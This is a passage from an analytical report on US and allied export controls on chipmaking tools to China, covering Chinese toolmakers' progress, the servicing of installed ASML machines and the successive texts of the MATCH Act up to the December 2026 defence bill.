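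Chinese lithography is far behind. State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth only about 850 million yuan ($121 million). The average order was about $290,000, so most must have been for parts or simple equipment. Chinese customers spent about twenty times the value of all 421 orders on ASML machines in one quarter of 2024.

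### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Etching is good evidence that controls can help Chinese toolmakers. A new machine spoils wafers while engineers learn to run it, so a fab with a reliable American machine has little reason to try a Chinese one. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". This changed once US restrictions left Chinese fabs no choice. Naura also developed replacements for the worn parts that hold wafers in place in Lam Research machines that Lam could no longer service.

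After the US listed YMTC, the company also strengthened its ties with AMEC. AMEC is now building a research base in Wuhan, where YMTC has its fabs, and its subsidiary there should start work in early 2027, according to TrendForce. Toolmakers benefit a great deal from a customer that will test their machines and report problems.

Supporters of the controls reply that China had been trying to replace foreign suppliers for years. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* dates the government's most ambitious effort to 2014 and 2015 and puts its public funding at an estimated $150 billion. The plan called for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025. AMEC launched an etching machine for deep, narrow holes in 2015, seven years before the first broad US rules on tools.

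The main state chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, also grew before and after the controls. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. Growth was somewhat faster after 2022, but three rounds are too few to show that the controls caused the difference. The fund also invests in chipmakers as well as toolmakers.

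Still, eight years of subsidies had not persuaded SMIC to trust Chinese tools. The government could pay companies to develop machines, but fabs had to risk their own production on them. The controls removed the better alternative, foreign tools. CSIS similarly argues that Chinese chip buyers who fear losing foreign supplies have a new reason to support local suppliers.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market also rose quickly, from 14 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in 2025. The first figure is McGuire's and the second comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, so part of the rise may reflect a difference in method. Some of it may also reflect lower imports in 2025, after fabs had stocked up on foreign tools. A consistent series going back to about 2018 would be much better evidence, because it would show whether growth accelerated after 2022 or merely continued. Naura's patent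 filings are also inconclusive. It filed 779 in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020 or 2021, but a company growing this fast would probably have filed more anyway.

Differences between types of tool suggest that controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for Chinese toolmakers to progress. Chinese companies now meet about half of domestic demand for cleaning and resist-removal tools, even though fabs making older chips could still import most of these tools. China lost access to EUV lithography machines in 2019 and still depends on ASML for lithography, despite the government's great effort to replace them. The greater technical difficulty of lithography explains much of this contrast. Controls probably speed up Chinese toolmakers most when they already have a nearly usable product and mainly lack customers, as they did in etching.

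The 50 per cent rule weakens the objection to further controls. Fabs must now buy Chinese tools even when they could import better ones, so Naura and AMEC would keep many of their new customers if the US lifted its restrictions. The rule may be partly a response to the controls, but repealing them would not necessarily reverse it. A broader ban would still give Chinese toolmakers extra orders from the other half of the market, though ChinaTalk expects that China would struggle to build enough machines to replace Tokyo Electron's immediately.

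## Servicing of machines already installed in Chinese fabs

Chinese fabs that stocked up on foreign machines still need them serviced. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its toolmakers from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs without a licence, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so. The American Enterprise Institute wants governments to restrict servicing as well as sales, and the MATCH Act would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to do this. A servicing ban could reduce the installed machines' output, but experts disagree about how much and how quickly.

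### What servicing consists of

ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at Chinese fabs full time to inspect and calibrate machines, replace worn parts and repair faults, according to ChinaTalk. Shen Bo, ASML's China president, said in 2023 that customers often phoned his staff at two or three in the morning. He said a machine could process more than 300 wafers an hour. At that rate, a fab would lose about 2,400 wafer exposures in an eight-hour breakdown.

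Calibration matters most in lithography, because heat and wear increase a machine's overlay error. Engineers measure the error and correct it, largely through software. *Lithography*, a 2024 article by an anonymous industry veteran writing as Lithos Graphien, attributes many of the overlay improvements in ASML's machines to software, such as new correction algorithms.

The light source also wears out. An immersion machine gets its 193-nm light from an excimer laser, which makes ultraviolet pulses from a mixture of gases. ChinaTalk reports that replacing a worn-out laser requires at least one ASML engineer. The new laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Etching machines also need a steady supply of parts, because their plasma erodes the chamber as well as the wafer.

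### How many machines there are, and what servicing earns

The figure of 1,400 ASML machines in China comes from Shen's interview in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), in which Shen expected the company to have installed nearly that many by the end of that year. The count includes metrology machines, and it must have grown since, because ASML sold heavily to China in 2024.

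Far fewer of these machines can make AI chips. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported that 270 of the 343 immersion machines in China were ASML models capable of making 7-nm chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives a similar total of an estimated 350 immersion machines, worth over $25 billion. Based on the name, @lithos_graphein seems to be the anonymous engineer who wrote the 2024 article, so the two pieces should probably count as one expert's view.

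ASML supported its Chinese customers in 2023 with 12 warehouses and logistics centres, a repair centre and more than 1,600 employees, up from about 500 in early 2018. These employees included developers of software and inspection equipment as well as service engineers. ASML later planned to replace the repair centre with a larger one in Beijing, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*.

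Estimates of ASML's service revenue in China usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, presumably per year, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). TrendForce reported that ASML expected worldwide revenue of €30–35 billion in 2025, so servicing in China would account for less than 5 per cent. ChinaTalk's statement that such servicing brings in as much as 25 per cent of a company's income therefore looks far too high for ASML. That figure is closer to the worldwide share from servicing and upgrades, which brought in €5.62 billion in 2023, about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

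American companies have already lost some of this income. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that halting maintenance for some Chinese customers cost Applied Materials $400 million in its 2025 financial year.

### Unequal rules for the same fab

If etching machines from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron break down on the same 7-nm line in a Chinese-owned fab, Lam needs a US licence to repair its machine, and BIS would normally refuse. Lam cannot avoid the rule by sending a Chinese employee, as Evertiq noted in its summary of an analysis by the research firm IDTechEx. Tokyo Electron can send its engineers, because Japan has no equivalent restriction on services.

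According to Lithos Graphien, the Netherlands licenses goods but not technical services, so ASML's engineers can work in a Chinese fab without a licence. But the Dutch foreign ministry said in September 2024 that ASML did need a licence to provide spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i (Taipei Times, 2024). US rules also limit ASML's servicing. Peter Wennink, then the company's chief executive, said in 2024 that it could not use restricted American content to service "a limited number of systems".

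The United States has pressed its allies to restrict servicing. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said he was discussing with allies which equipment it was important to stop servicing and what their laws allowed, Export Compliance Daily reported. Later that year Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best immersion machines in China when they expired at the end of 2024. Washington had threatened to act alone if the Dutch did not act, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*.

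Evertiq predicted that the affected machines would become inoperable from 2025 once support ended. But the Dutch ministry indicated that it was not planning additional restrictions on servicing, and support apparently continued, so the prediction was never tested. In November, McGuire (2025) told Congress that advanced Chinese fabs could still get allied parts and servicing, and ChinaTalk found the same in 2026.

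### What happened when American engineers left

American suppliers' withdrawal in 2022 is the closest thing to a test of how a fab runs without them. Within about a week of the October rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Lam's chief executive said the company had "ceased shipments and support as required", and its total losses from the rules were expected to reach as much as $2.5 billion (Tech Wire Asia's *US chip ban on China may cost Lam Research a staggering US$2.5bn* (2022)).

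IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector* reported that American employees had resigned from CXMT, Hangzhou HFC Semiconductor and a research fab in Shanghai, as well as from YMTC. ASML was still working out which fabs its American staff had to avoid, according to the South China Morning Post.

YMTC grew after the toolmakers' engineers left, although Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* had forecast that it would eventually have to reduce or even stop production if its employees could not install new machines and repair old ones. When the engineers left, YMTC was mass-producing 128-layer NAND and had announced a 232-layer chip, while CXMT's main products used a 19-nm process. By 2026, YMTC had reached 267 layers and supplied about a sixth of the world's NAND, and CXMT had begun trial production of HBM3E.

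These results rule out a lasting stoppage, but YMTC could have lost months of output or accepted worse yields in 2023 and still have reached its 2026 position. Monthly output and yield figures from late 2022 onwards would show how large the disruption was and how quickly production recovered.

Tokyo Electron could still service its own machines at YMTC and sell it new ones, and Naura made replacements for worn parts in Lam machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that other companies had begun servicing machines whose makers had left, and that the fabs using them were still running normally (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). Fouquet has a commercial reason to call a servicing ban useless, but YMTC's growth supports his claim.

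The evidence is strongest for etching, because NAND depends on deep etching and Lam was one of YMTC's main suppliers. YMTC also managed without KLA's staff, although KLA dominates inspection and measurement. A fab with a failing inspection machine can keep producing for a while, but it will probably ruin more wafers before anyone notices a fault.

The withdrawal was also only partial. Applied Materials lost $400 million of maintenance income in 2025, so it had evidently kept servicing some Chinese customers until about then. American companies could keep supporting fabs that made older chips, so their parts and trained engineers stayed in China.

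The withdrawal also does not show what would happen to lithography if ASML's support ended, because the fabs kept that support for the machines they would find hardest to replace. They could also turn to Japanese suppliers for etching and deposition. If Dutch and Japanese companies left as well, fabs would have to rely on their own engineers, Chinese suppliers and whatever they could get through unofficial channels.

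### People, parts and software

Skilled people would be the easiest to replace. ChinaTalk points out that most field engineers for ASML and Tokyo Electron are Chinese nationals hired locally, and that toolmakers also use subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, fabs or Chinese service firms could hire these engineers, probably at higher salaries. Some specialised jobs still require people from the Netherlands or elsewhere, so local staff could take over routine work sooner than rare and difficult repairs.

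ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem. Fabs could stockpile them, strip them from idle machines or buy from unauthorised sellers, who are common in the industry. A reader of the 2024 lithography article pointed to a Dutch news report that Russia was getting spare parts for old ASML machines, mostly through China. If governments banned servicing only in advanced fabs, those fabs could also get parts from other fabs, because restricted and unrestricted machines share most of their spare parts. ASML would need to know where each part ended up.

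China has the clearest alternative for lasers. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, could supply light sources if Cymer and Gigaphoton stopped, but gives no figures for how many RSLaser can make or how long they last. The sensors, the lenses and the precision stages that move the wafer would be harder to copy, especially the lenses, because China is weak in optics.

A machine that lost software updates could still run on the software it already has. But ASML could use an update to make a machine less accurate. Lithos Graphien proposed in 2024 that the company remotely increase the overlay error of restricted machines to 2.5 nm, so that Chinese fabs could still use them, but only for older chips. In the earlier example with 20 nm gaps, this would raise the worst-case change in each gap from 16 to 25 per cent. Another reader objected that Chinese engineers would find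 a way to restore the original performance.

The knowledge needed for calibration is a more lasting difficulty. After replacing a lens or a stage, an engineer has to recalibrate the whole machine, which takes diagnostic software and data. According to @lithos_graphein, the machines produce data that even the fabs using them cannot see. A Chinese service company would at first lack ASML's experience with that data, though it would gain access to it once it took over the machines. @lithos_graphein expects the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna to take them over and use the data to develop its own machines.

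| Input | What a fab could use instead | Likely effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Former ASML and Tokyo Electron staff, subcontractors | Slower repairs, especially of unusual faults |
| Parts | Stockpiles, idle machines, unofficial sellers, Chinese copies | Machines stop for good when a critical part runs out |
| Software and data | Existing software, Chinese engineers' own tools | Gradual loss of accuracy, and difficulty calibrating new parts |

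Precision lithography parts are therefore probably the hardest to replace. Software and data come next, partly because a fab needs them to make a new part work. The gap is smaller in all three areas for etching machines, because Chinese companies already make comparable tools and have had four years to learn how to maintain American ones.

### Whether fabs would stop within a year

ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. It argues that fabs would not stop suddenly, but that losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Lithos Graphien wrote that immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. In that account, machines cut off at the end of 2024 would have lasted well into 2025 and perhaps beyond, but each would eventually become useless without parts.

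A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the failure rate. Suppose that every month a fixed share of the 270 ASML machines fails in a way that nobody in China can repair. The number still running is then

machines running = 270 × (1 − monthly loss rate)^months

The rates in the table are illustrative, because ASML's failure data are not public.

| Machines lost per month | Running after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
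|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 212 | 166 | 80 |
| 5% | 146 | 79 | 12 |
| 10% | 76 | 22 | fewer than 1 |

For 95 per cent of the machines to stop within a year, more than a fifth of those still running would have to fail permanently each month. That seems unlikely for machines that run for months without maintenance. The one-year claim is more plausible if every machine needs the same part on a fixed schedule, because they could then all stop soon after stocks ran out. Lasers might be such a part, so the quality and output of RSLaser's products matter a great deal.

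China also has many more machines than it needs for its current output of advanced logic chips. At the earlier upper limit of 30,000 wafers a year per machine, 20,000 wafers a month would require only eight machines (20,000 × 12 / 30,000), though a real fab would need several times as many. Even if only 76 of the 270 machines kept working, the government could try to reserve them for AI chips, leaving fewer for memory and older logic. But moving a machine to another fab and recalibrating it without ASML would be difficult, so the working machines might not be where the government wanted them.

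A machine can also become useless for AI chips long before it stops working. If its overlay error grows, it may still make 28-nm chips but ruin most of the large dies on a 7-nm wafer, so advanced production could fall faster than the table suggests. A ban on Dutch and Japanese servicing would more likely reduce yields and gradually disable machines over several years than cause a general stoppage within a year.

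Whether such a decline would hold China back for long depends on when its own machines can replace the lost ones. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to reach volume production with Chinese-made immersion machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. @lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early, unless ASML's departure gives a Chinese company access to the installed machines. If losses ran at 2 per cent a month, about 80 of the 270 machines would still be running after five years, the end of UBS's range. At 5 per cent, about 80 would be left after only two years, probably too few to keep advanced production at its present level until Chinese replacements arrived in quantity.

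## The MATCH Act, what it would require and how its text changed

The MATCH Act is meant to close several gaps in the tool controls, including sales of older immersion machines, exports of allied parts to Chinese toolmakers, and allied companies' servicing in advanced fabs. The bill would give allied governments a deadline to stop this trade under their own laws. If they missed it, the United States would have to apply its own controls to their companies' exports.

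Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the MATCH Act in the House as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Four senators introduced their own version, S. 4281, on 13 April. By 9 December neither had become law, but negotiators had put a softened version into the annual defence bill, which was awaiting final votes in both chambers.

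### The timetable for allied governments

In the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. BIS and the State Department would carry out most of the bill's requirements, in coordination with the Defense and Energy Departments.

| Days after enactment | What the US agencies would have to do |
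|---|---|
| 0 | Start talks with allied governments |
| 60 | Send Congress a list of covered tools and facilities, and update it every year |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks, on possible incentives and on which allies have not matched US controls |
| 150 | Tighten US controls, and either certify that every allied supplier country has matched them or name those that have not |
| 180 | Send Congress the first annual report on the controls |
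| 240 | Meet the 150-day deadline for allies, if the agencies have used their one waiver of up to 90 days |
| 5 years | None: the act expires |

An allied supplier country is any country that makes covered tools and is not a "country of concern". The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. Covered tools include components, so Zeiss's optics would probably make Germany an allied supplier, alongside the Netherlands and Japan.

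An ally could match US controls by copying them or by adopting other controls and licensing policies with "the same practical effect". The second option suits the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules formally apply to almost every destination. The Dutch government, for example, could refuse licences for exports to China without needing a law that singled out China.

The agencies could certify success only if every allied supplier country had matched US controls. If one had not, the United States would extend its export controls to goods from that country, while goods from the others would stay under their own governments' rules. The clause on servicing has no such limit. Read literally, it would oblige BIS to require US licences for servicing by companies from every country, including those that had matched, if even one country had not.

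The agencies could use the waiver only if an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps to match the US controls. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, which is a serious risk whenever a deadline is announced in advance. ASML shipped about 90 immersion machines to China in 2024. At that rate, Chinese fabs would receive about 37 more in 150 days and 59 in 240 days, unless the Dutch government began refusing licences earlier.

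If an ally adopted matching controls after the deadline, the agencies could lift the US controls on its exports. They would have to restore the US controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

### Which tools the bill covers

The bill covers a tool or component if the agencies determine that, on the date of enactment, no country of concern was making it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the world market leader's. Because that date is fixed, a tool that Chinese companies began making at that level in 2028 would still be covered. The bill does not define "high volume".

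The bill would put some tools on the list whatever the agencies concluded about Chinese progress. These include all tools, materials and software that already need a licence for any destination in a country of concern. They also include all immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching equipment, cobalt deposition equipment, and the deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias. The bill covers these "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That would remove the 1.50 nm overlay error threshold that left ASML's 1980i outside the strictest US controls.

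The bill also presumes that everything in three of BIS's control categories is covered. BIS created one of them, 3B993, in December 2024 for tools that fabs use for both older and advanced chips. The agencies could take a tool off the list only if they determined that it did not belong there, whereas under present rules BIS has to justify adding a tool.

The bill requires countrywide controls on covered tools, with a policy of denial. The controls apply to exports, transfers within China and servicing. A Chinese fab making 28-nm chips for cars would therefore lose access to new immersion machines and to ASML's maintenance of the ones it already owns.

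The bill excludes fabs that exist on the date of enactment and belong to companies with headquarters and ultimate parents outside the countries of concern. The plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own in China qualify. Any plant they built later would not, and an existing plant would lose the exclusion if a Chinese company bought it. These companies would still have to apply for American tools under the current system of yearly US approvals.

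### Which fabs and companies the bill covers

The act would set stricter rules for "covered facilities", which could receive almost nothing from the United States or its allies without a licence. Any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips is a covered facility, unless it is an existing foreign-owned fab.

The bill also covers every facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or controls, or ever has, regardless of what the facility makes. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the announcement from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists the same five chipmakers. An exporter would no longer have to find out whether a particular SMIC building made 14-nm or 28-nm chips.

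Tom's Hardware pointed out that Congress would designate these five companies by statute. That would prevent BIS from delaying a decision about CXMT, as it has done with the Entity List.

The act would also cover facilities under common ownership with any of these companies, including those of sister companies, which BIS's suspended affiliates rule leaves out. SwaySure and PST, for example, share a Shenzhen owner with the toolmaker SiCarrier, so their fabs would be covered facilities even if BIS had never listed them.

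The definition also extends to any company that has a joint venture, a joint development agreement or a "collaboration agreement" with one of the named firms, and this part is not limited to facilities in China. As written, it could cover a European chipmaker's own fab in Europe if the company had developed a process with Hua Hong. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and the House committee later removed the provision.

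### Which goods the United States could claim

The ban on supplying covered facilities applies to all "applicable items", a much wider class than chipmaking tools. An applicable item is anything that is, or could be made, subject to US export rules. The bill gives three examples of foreign-made goods that qualify:

- goods made with US technology or software, or by plants or major components that are themselves products of it
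- goods with any controlled US content at all, so the de minimis threshold is zero
- goods that contain a chip, on the presumption that someone designed or made the chip with US technology, software or equipment

BIS already uses similar tests for chipmaking tools under its December 2024 rule, but exempts most shipments from 33 countries. The bill would extend the tests to ordinary goods for covered facilities and end the exemption for any ally that did not match US controls.

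The MATCH Act would restrict trade in parts for chipmaking tools. Suppose a Japanese company sells a vacuum pump to Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, and the pump's controller contains a chip from Taiwan. Japan has no general ban on such sales to Chinese toolmakers. Under the bill, Naura's factory would be a covered facility and the chip would make the pump an applicable item. Japan would have to refuse the sale, or the United States would prohibit it.

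A chemical that a Japanese company made from its own recipe, with Japanese equipment and no American ingredients, would be a harder case because it contains no chip and meets none of the three tests. The United States could still try to cover it using the bill's general phrase about items that the country could make subject to its rules, but the bill does not limit that phrase, and a court might have to.

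### One immersion machine and one spare part

ASML's NXT:1980i shows what the Act would change for a single machine. ASML currently needs a licence to send one to China, which the Dutch government can grant. Suppose the buyer is an unlisted Chinese company that makes 28-nm chips.

If the Netherlands matched US controls, ASML would apply to the Dutch government for a licence, as it does now, but the government would refuse, and the United States would not need to intervene. If the Netherlands did not match them, the agencies would name it in their report to Congress on day 150, and BIS would issue a rule to claim jurisdiction over the machine, which would be an applicable item because it contains chips. ASML would then need a US licence, which BIS would refuse, so the Chinese fab would get no machine in either case.

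If a sensor fails in a 1980i that SMIC already uses to make 7-nm chips, ASML currently needs a Dutch licence to supply a replacement, but its engineer can install it without a licence. The MATCH Act treats the sensor and the engineer's visit separately, and would restrict both.

| Transaction | Rules in late 2026 | If the Netherlands matches | If the Netherlands does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
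| A 1980i for a Chinese-owned 28-nm fab | Dutch licence, which the government may grant | Dutch government refuses | BIS refuses |
| A 1980i for SK Hynix's existing Chinese fab | Dutch licence, which the government may grant | Outside the bill's countrywide controls | Outside the bill's countrywide controls |
| A spare sensor for SMIC's 1980i | Dutch licence, which the government may grant | Dutch government refuses | BIS refuses |
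| An ASML engineer's visit to fit the sensor | No Dutch licence | Dutch government refuses | BIS refuses |

The definition of servicing is broad, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and even sharing good maintenance practices. ASML could not avoid the rule by mailing the sensor and guiding SMIC's staff through the job on a video call.

A replacement lens from Zeiss might contain no chips or American material, so the United States could find it harder to claim jurisdiction over the lens than over a sensor. But ASML would still need a licence to install it, because the machine it goes into is full of chips and is therefore an applicable item. The bill would have much less effect if SMIC bought the lens through a trader and had its own engineers install it.

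The text also suggests that BIS could stop exports without claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine, by restricting what foreign companies do with essential American components, such as the lasers that Cymer makes in California for ASML's immersion machines. BIS could allow Cymer to ship lasers to the Netherlands only for machines that ASML would not send to China. ASML would then have to give up those Chinese sales or find another laser.

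### What the House committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 22 April. Baumgartner offered the replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Only two of the 22 bills it approved that day drew more opposition. Members also adopted another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, so the bill that left the committee may differ from the substitute in some details.

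At the same meeting, members approved two bills related to weaknesses in enforcement. One would raise civil penalties for export violations, and the other would speed up Entity List decisions. No one voted against either bill.

The committee's substitute would give allies 240 days instead of 150 and shorten the longest waiver from 90 days to 60. With the full waiver, allies would have 300 days, up from 240 in the original bill. The agencies would get 90 days instead of 60 to identify tools and facilities, and would report on the talks after 120 days.

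If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the original text and until 28 August 2027 under the committee's version. At its 2024 rate of sales, ASML could send about 22 more immersion machines to China in the extra 90 days.

**Licensing.** The committee replaced the policy of denial for exports with a presumption of denial. This lets a company argue for an exception, which officials would have little room to grant under a policy of denial. The practical difference may be small, since BIS and its allied counterparts would refuse by default under both.

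The change for servicing is larger. The original text requires a licence for servicing and a policy of denying applications. The committee text requires only the licence, as Reuters reported at the time. A government could therefore match US controls on servicing while approving every visit. However, the agencies must certify each year that all applications for servicing "are reviewed under the same standard". The standard could be the presumption of denial in the preceding paragraph, or the phrase could merely mean that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike. Under the second reading, ASML's engineers could keep working at SMIC if both governments agreed to allow it.

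The committee text no longer names cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition or tools for through-silicon vias. As Reuters reported, the explicit ban on cryogenic etching machines is gone, but the agencies could still add these machines to the list if they found that China did not make comparable ones in high volume. The best tools for through-silicon vias are still covered, because BIS already has them on its countrywide list and the committee text includes everything in that category.

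The text appears to cover all immersion DUV machines through a technical reference, though it does not name them either. It includes lithography machines that meet the description in part of category 3B993, "excluding the parameters" in one paragraph. BIS had moved the less accurate immersion machines into this category in December 2024. The excluded paragraph appears to contain the overlay range of 1.50 to 2.4 nm. Without that range, the description would cover immersion machines however large their overlay error, including older ones that BIS had never controlled. The more accurate machines are already on the countrywide list.

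Most other tools in 3B993, including machines that etch the deep, narrow holes in DRAM, lost their presumption of coverage. An unlisted Chinese fab making older chips could keep buying these tools unless the agencies added them, but CXMT could not, because separate rules apply to covered facilities.

The committee also dropped the fixed date from the test of Chinese capability. A tool could now come off the list once Chinese companies made a good equivalent in volume, unless it belonged to one of the categories the bill always covers. The agencies would also have to consider particular components, including optics, lasers, power generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place.

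**Facilities.** The revised definition drops Huawei and Hua Hong, along with affiliates, business partners and facilities that a named company used to own. Huawei's and Hua Hong's fabs would still count if they made advanced-node chips, but Hua Hong's older plants would not count automatically. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain through a reference to an earlier defence act, provided that US controls on buyers or uses already restricted them on 1 January 2026. The text specifically mentions BIS's January 2025 rule, which covers makers of advanced DRAM whether or not they are on the Entity List. That mention seems intended to keep CXMT within the definition.

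Chinese toolmakers also remain covered, so the change does not reopen sales of pumps and power supplies to Naura. But SwaySure and PST would no longer be covered just because they share an owner with SiCarrier.

The committee made the bill stricter in some respects. It added licensing "policies or practices" to the ways an ally could weaken its controls, so an allied government that kept a strict rule but quietly approved licences could lose its exemption from US controls. This matters because the Dutch government does not have to publish its licensing policy. Before lifting US controls, the agencies would have to show Congress their evidence that the ally had matched them and explain how they would monitor the ally.

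The text lists more ways to reach foreign companies. BIS could remove exemptions for allied countries, such as the one that covers 33 countries. It could also clarify how it applies General Prohibition 10, a rule against selling, servicing or otherwise dealing in goods that one knows to be involved in an export violation. If a machine had reached a Chinese fab unlawfully, a company that later repaired it could also be breaking US law. BIS would have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers and component suppliers to explain the new rules and the penalties.

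A new clause favours American toolmakers by stating that the act does not direct the agencies to adopt unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. Lam Research and Applied Materials could cite it to argue that BIS should not bar sales that their Japanese competitors can still make. The clause is hard to reconcile with the requirement that BIS tighten controls on American tools by day 240 in any case. If the United States could not make an ally's companies comply, BIS might have to choose between the clause and that requirement.

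### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), came from Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. It keeps the original House deadlines and the policy of denial for servicing, and it names immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching and the five chipmakers.

The House and Senate bills differ mainly in how the United States would come to impose controls on an ally. Under the House bill, it would impose them unless the agencies certify that every ally has matched US controls. The Senate bill has the agencies judge each country separately. Before imposing controls on the Netherlands, for example, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels, that the talks had failed and that further delay would materially harm US national security. An administration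 that wanted to avoid a dispute might decline to certify this. It would then miss a legal deadline, but the controls would not take effect automatically.

The senators also wrote that a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives for allies, was the best and most lasting way to align controls. But their bill's definition of a covered tool is potentially wider than the House bill's. Chinese production counts as sufficient only if it could meet 75 per cent of demand from all countries of concern. To count as comparable, a Chinese tool must be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

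Chinese companies are stronger in cleaning tools than in any other type of chipmaking tool, yet they meet only about half of China's demand for them. Under the Senate test, the agencies could therefore class foreign cleaning tools as a chokepoint and ban their sale to the whole of China, even though fabs making simple chips use them too. Applied literally, the test might cover most types of chipmaking tool.

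The Senate bill has no expiry date, while both House texts expire after five years. Descriptions of the MATCH Act as nearly permanent therefore fit only the Senate version. Expiry would not necessarily end the controls, because BIS has its own authority to restrict exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and could probably keep the same rules after the MATCH Act stopped requiring them.

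### From separate bills to the defence bill

Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. In June, Baumgartner submitted a version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

This version follows the committee text closely, with a few concessions. The agencies would consult allies when drawing up the list of tools. They could send their certifications and reports to Congress confidentially, which would spare an allied government public criticism but make its compliance harder for outsiders to check. The test of Chinese capability now compares Chinese tools with US and allied tools in general, rather than with the market leader's. A Chinese etching machine that matched a second-rank supplier's might pass while falling short of Lam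 Research's best.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against, as Adams (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. The June text is evidence only of what Baumgartner wanted the House to pass, because a submitted amendment is not guaranteed a vote. The vote on the bill was close because of arguments about military spending and the war with Iran, so it is a poor measure of support for chip controls.

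Senate leaders planned to include the MATCH Act in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, along with two companion bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report of 15 July republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators. The Trump administration had not yet stated its position publicly. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the Iran war, so the chip measures had to wait.

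On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he backed the chip bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. S. 4281 had gone to Scott's committee in April, and its chairman has great influence over whether such a bill moves forward.

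Five days later, House Republicans released the negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes the MATCH Act, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

Chris McGuire told Reuters that negotiators had softened the original MATCH Act, but that it would still bar exporters from using American technology in several important types of advanced tool that they can now sell to China. Baumgartner said it would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting, adds that the text presses allies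 to stop servicing tools in Chinese fabs.

These descriptions leave unclear whether the December text covers every immersion DUV machine. McGuire's reference to advanced tools now on sale fits the 1980i, probably the most important of them. But "several" tools could mean a short list that omits the oldest immersion models. His wording also suggests the ban depends on the US technology in a foreign tool, as in the earlier versions.

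The table compares the versions. For the December text, it gives only what the news reports describe.

| | House, as introduced (2 April) | Senate bill (13 April) | House committee (22 April) | Submitted for House defence bill (June) | Negotiated defence bill (8 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
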